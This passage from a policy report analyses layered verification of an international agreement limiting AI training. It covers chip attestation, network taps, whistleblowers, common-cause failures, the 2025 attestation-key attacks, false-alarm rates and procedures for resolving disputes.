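Baker and colleagues group the checks into six verification layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods meant to cover all four of their subgoals, from checking that the declarations are true to checking that there are no hidden sites.

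| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions built into AI chips, including attestation | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices that record data passing between machines | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, combined with reruns of declared work | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
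| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report | The state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Employees who give something away without meaning to | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties struggle to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues conclude that a full version of any one layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. They interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every method of cheating they had identified. But nobody has yet built or attacked many of these systems, and they think states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

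States that signed an agreement soon would have six partial layers of verification, and fewer would work against some violations. Taps and sensors at declared sites cannot reveal hidden sites. To cover those, Baker and colleagues add a record of each chip's movements from factory to destruction, and servers that refuse to run forbidden work. Without these, the verifier would have only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to find a hidden data centre. Negotiators should therefore count the layers separately for each kind of violation.

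### What a lost layer costs

Suppose three layers each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, and are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. The chance that at least one detects the violation is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent.

If the prover secretly disables one of the three layers, the chance of detection falls from 87.5 percent to 75 percent (1 − 0.5²). In the earlier deterrence example, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection rose above one in three, so even a single working layer, with its 50 percent chance of detection, would be enough to deter it.

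The result changes if the layers can fail together. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one cause defeats all three, and that otherwise they work as before. The chance of detection is then 0.7 × 87.5%, or about 61 percent, which is a bigger loss than from the certain failure of one layer.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 87.5% |
| The same, with one layer disabled | 75% |
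| Three layers, with a 30 percent chance that one cause defeats all of them | 61% |
| Six layers, with a 30 percent chance that one cause defeats all of them | 69% |
| Six layers in two groups of three, each group with its own separate 30 percent chance of complete failure | 85% |

Going from three layers to six adds only eight percentage points if a single cause can still defeat them all. Arranging the same six layers so that no single cause can defeat more than three adds another 16 points. A government with a limited budget should therefore look for checks that fail for different reasons before adding more of the same kind.

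Layers can also make each other stronger. An interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because software enforces approvals and staff test for anomalies. A state that tampered with chips to defeat attestation would therefore create more potential witnesses for interviews and whistleblower programmes. Cankaya adds that the verifier would notice if its devices were switched off, so the prover would have to make them produce plausible false records while getting past every other layer.

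### What could defeat several layers at once

The chip features, taps and sensors could share a supplier. Most taps work best close to the AI chips, where the networking hardware is often proprietary or packaged with the chip. The verifier may also want to rerun declared work on the same model of chip the prover used. If that model had a backdoor, it could falsify both the chip's attestation and the rerun meant to check it. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same tests on other kinds of hardware, which would expose a backdoor unless someone had coordinated the tampering across all of them.

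Shared code is harder to avoid, because the usual way to build trust encourages it. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, open design for their monitoring devices, so that everyone can examine it. That makes a deliberate backdoor less likely, but any mistake the examiners overlook will be in every device. A program that misreads one type of record could miss the same violation at 50 sites. States could reduce the risk by agreeing on one specification and having two teams write separate programs for it, though both teams could still misunderstand the specification in the same way.

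The broadest common cause of joint failure is probably that one intelligence service controls the site. The service that helps technicians lay a hidden cable past the tap can also choose who attends interviews, threaten possible whistleblowers and plant false documents for foreign spies to find. The prover always has this control over its own territory, so a 30 percent chance of joint failure may be too low an estimate for a secret military project. This makes evidence from outside the site valuable, such as a count of chips at a foreign factory, which does not depend on what happens to the engineers who later use them.

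Reports can also share a source without their readers realising it. Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, German and American accounts of mobile weapons laboratories both relied on the informant Curveball. Counting them as independent would have made a false story look confirmed. Under an AI agreement, a verifier should trace each piece of evidence to the person or instrument that produced it before counting it.

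### What a distrusted chip can still contribute

Attacks demonstrated in 2025 made it harder to rely on attestation alone. Researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors, SecurityWeek reported. These sometimes included the keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two related attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier.

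Nvidia's AI chips were affected too, because their confidential computing depends on the processor in the host machine. With the stolen keys, an attacker could run AI work without the protections that attestation was meant to confirm. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* cites a warning in Ars Technica that AI, finance and defence companies rely heavily on these features.

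*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, reports that Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their security guarantees, and that AMD plans no firmware update. It also reports that the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical contents, which still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Under a treaty, however, the party under suspicion has physical access to the hardware.

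Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access by a capable state undermines every form of hardware governance. They advise assuming that a system has weaknesses unless experts have subjected it to extreme scrutiny for years or decades. Intel's count of vulnerabilities supports this advice, with 55 disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

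A distrusted attestation still has some value as evidence, but less if a cheater is more likely to be able to forge it. Suppose a verifier sees a 20 percent chance that the prover is cheating at a site. If it thinks a cheater would have a 90 percent chance of forging the chips' reports, valid reports should lower its estimate only to about 18 percent. If it puts the chance of forgery at 10 percent, the same reports should lower the estimate to about 2 percent.

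A missing or inconsistent report can be more useful than a valid one, because an honest prover can usually produce a valid report, so a failure gives the verifier a reason to investigate. Attestation also makes cheating harder, because forged reports have to match the tap's records and the electricity use. But small university teams carried out the 2025 attacks, so extracting a key may involve far fewer potential witnesses than changing a chip's design.

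Physical safeguards can make attestation more valuable. Harack and colleagues describe keeping chips under watch from manufacture through installation and use, so that a prover would have to attack a chip in front of cameras or inspectors. They call this compound verification, because one check makes up for a weakness in another. It helps against tampering after the chip is made, but not against a backdoor in the design.

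Negotiators who want to use attestation between rivals should first check that the agreement would work without it. If the chip features were one of the three layers in the example, ignoring them would leave a 75 percent chance of detection, or about 53 percent with the 30 percent common cause. Either would meet the earlier deterrence threshold. If the other layers were not enough on their own, the agreement would in practice depend on a chip that one side had refused to trust.

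### Two trust anchors in parallel

Harack and colleagues propose that confidential computing on the AI chips and separate network devices each produce commitments in parallel. Because the two mechanisms have different roots of trust, a prover would have to defeat both to hide a violation.

In one example, a cheater has a 20 percent chance of defeating one mechanism and a 5 percent chance of defeating the other. If the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. Rivals that reject each other's chips would gain much less from combining chips with network devices. If a cheater had a 90 percent chance of defeating the chips and a 5 percent chance of defeating the network devices, adding the chips would lower its chance of success only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent.

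The two mechanisms also meet in one place. In Harack and colleagues' design, the prover brings the data behind both sets of commitments to a neutral data centre, where confidential computing runs the final tests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the prover could control those tests. Its overall chance of success would rise from 1 percent to

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.01) = 10.9 percent.

Nearly all the remaining risk would come from the neutral data centre, however good the two mechanisms were. Replacing confidential computing there with computers that each side trusts separately would remove one shared weakness. Harack and colleagues also suggest that states could build neutral sites in several countries, so they could repeat a disputed test at another site.

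Connecting two security systems can create new weaknesses. Harack and colleagues describe a designer who uses a chip's permanent secret key to encrypt its network traffic. Auditors would later need that key to read the traffic, but revealing it would destroy the prover's reason for trusting the chip. Harack and colleagues suggest generating a fresh key for each job instead. A system with two anchors therefore needs testing as a whole, even if engineers have already tested each half.

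### When an alarm sounds

Adding layers also increases false alarms. Suppose there are three independent layers, each with a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm in any month when the prover is honest. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 6 percent in a month (1 − 0.98³) and about 52 percent in a year. With six layers, the yearly chance is about 77 percent.

A single alarm may therefore prove little. If the verifier initially sees a 5 percent chance that the prover is cheating, an alarm from at least one of the three layers should raise that estimate to about 44 percent, which is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

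Requiring alarms from two layers would make the evidence much stronger. Two of the three would raise false alarms in the same month only about 0.1 percent of the time, so two alarms should raise the same suspicion to about 96 percent. But the chance of detecting a real violation would fall from 87.5 to 50 percent. If the prover had disabled one layer, both of the others would have to detect the violation, and the chance of that would be only 25 percent, too low to deter cheating in the earlier example. The parties could avoid this by letting one alarm start an investigation and requiring more evidence for a finding of guilt. The second alarm should come from a layer that does not share software with the first, since one bug could set off both.

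To judge whether an error caused an alarm, the parties need to know how often errors occur. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that put memory errors from causes such as cosmic rays at no more than about 30 per billion hours of a device's operation. If each chip counts as one device, a site with 200,000 chips would have at most about 50 such errors a year. Even if each error spoiled all of a chip's answers for a day, the 3,000 daily challenges described earlier would find a spoiled answer less than once a year. Memory errors of this kind could therefore explain a single mismatch, but not five in a month.

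The governments could measure false-alarm rates during a trial period and write them into the agreement. With the three layers above, errors alone would produce four or more alarms in about one year in 175, so a fourth unexplained alarm within a year could automatically move the case to the next stage. A cheater might respond by limiting itself to three suspicious incidents a year. To prevent a state from building up a serious violation out of small ones it can explain away, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, or a full penalty applied with some probability.

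They also describe a series of increasingly intrusive steps for resolving an ambiguous finding:

- The verifier asks for an explanation.
- It investigates the suspicious site or group more closely. If 0.01 percent of the records there concealed a violation, raising the number of random challenges from 3,000 to 30,000 would raise the chance of finding one from 26 to 95 percent.
- The prover discloses more. The tests might release a few thousand characters instead of a yes or no, and the prover's own employees could examine the declarations before any foreign inspector saw the code.
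- In an extreme case, the prover switches off some or all of its AI machines until the investigation ends.

Each step is more burdensome for the prover than the last, so the prover has a reason to keep good records and avoid triggering alarms through carelessness. The steps also have to be fast, because the example site of 200,000 chips could reach the training ceiling in about two weeks. A committee that met once a month might not discuss a violation until it was complete. The agreement should set a deadline of a few days for an explanation, followed by a pause or a visit.

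A joint commission could run this process. Krass, in a 1985 study quoted by Baker and colleagues, considered continuing consultation perhaps the most important form of cooperation in arms control. Krass wanted a permanent commission of experts to deal promptly and objectively with misunderstandings and technical violations.

The dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows why a commission also needs access to sites. The United States and the Soviet Union already had a standing commission where they could raise the dispute, but they had no agreed way to settle it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other's sites, and the dispute lasted six years.

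The International Atomic Energy Agency can resolve some ambiguous findings more decisively by recounting all the nuclear material at a plant, which it describes as "time consuming and costly". Recounting the chips at a 200,000-chip site would take 50 inspectors about seven working days at the rate assumed earlier. A recount could settle whether any chips were missing, but settling a dispute about what the chips had computed would require rerunning computations and checking records.

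Even a confirmed violation may be the work of a company acting alone, or of a customer who deceived the company, rather than of the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, because they should normally notice them before a foreign verifier does. A government could then point to a prompt report as some evidence of its good faith, and it would share the blame if it stayed silent about a violation it should have noticed.

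Cankaya's design does not settle what procedure would satisfy both governments, and he puts that question to other experts. He cites the mistaken belief that Iraq possessed prohibited weapons as an example of escalation on ambiguous evidence. The Krasnoyarsk radar illustrates the opposite danger, that a government can deny a real violation for years.

### Do many weak layers create false confidence?

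Sceptics can object that the arithmetic makes weak systems look strong. Nobody has measured a 50 percent detection rate for any of these layers against a hostile government. A minister who hears that six layers together are 98 percent reliable may not ask where the 50 percent came from or whether the layers are independent. The people responsible for each layer may also take less care because they expect the other layers to catch what they miss.

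One alternative is to concentrate effort on a single strong device. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, favour a secure processor that monitors an AI chip and blocks forbidden work. All parties could examine its open design, and the chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. They argue that an agreement has to prevent violations because AI could do so much harm that later penalties might come too late. If it worked, such a device would do more than a set of checks that only detect violations. But rivals would still have to trust the finished hardware, and one undiscovered flaw could defeat the arrangement.

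Adding layers can also create more ways for secrets to leak. Harack and colleagues note that a combination of mechanisms may threaten a state's security more than any one of them alone. If each of six layers had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing something important, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one did. A prover could reasonably refuse a weak layer that added little detection but gave foreign inspectors another device to install.

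Supporters of layered verification can reply that a cheater faces the same uncertainty. It has to judge whether it can beat every layer at once, and it may not know all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to let the public examine some technical details and keep others secret. Even a cheater that can practice on a copy of a network tap can't test in advance whether an engineer will reveal the cheating.

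Testing the layers together is a better way to avoid false confidence. The two governments could agree to hide 80 harmless violations in their own data centres during a trial and see which layers found each one. If each of three layers missed half and their failures were independent, all three should miss about ten of the 80. If all three missed 20, their failures would probably have a common cause, which the governments could look for before relying on the system.

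Such a trial would still leave out the cheating methods that each state keeps secret. The measured rates would therefore probably overstate the chance of catching a determined adversary, and the governments should leave a wide margin above the detection rate they need. A combined rate of 61 percent leaves some room above a threshold of one in three, but a rate of 35 percent would leave so little that a single undiscovered weakness could make cheating worthwhile.
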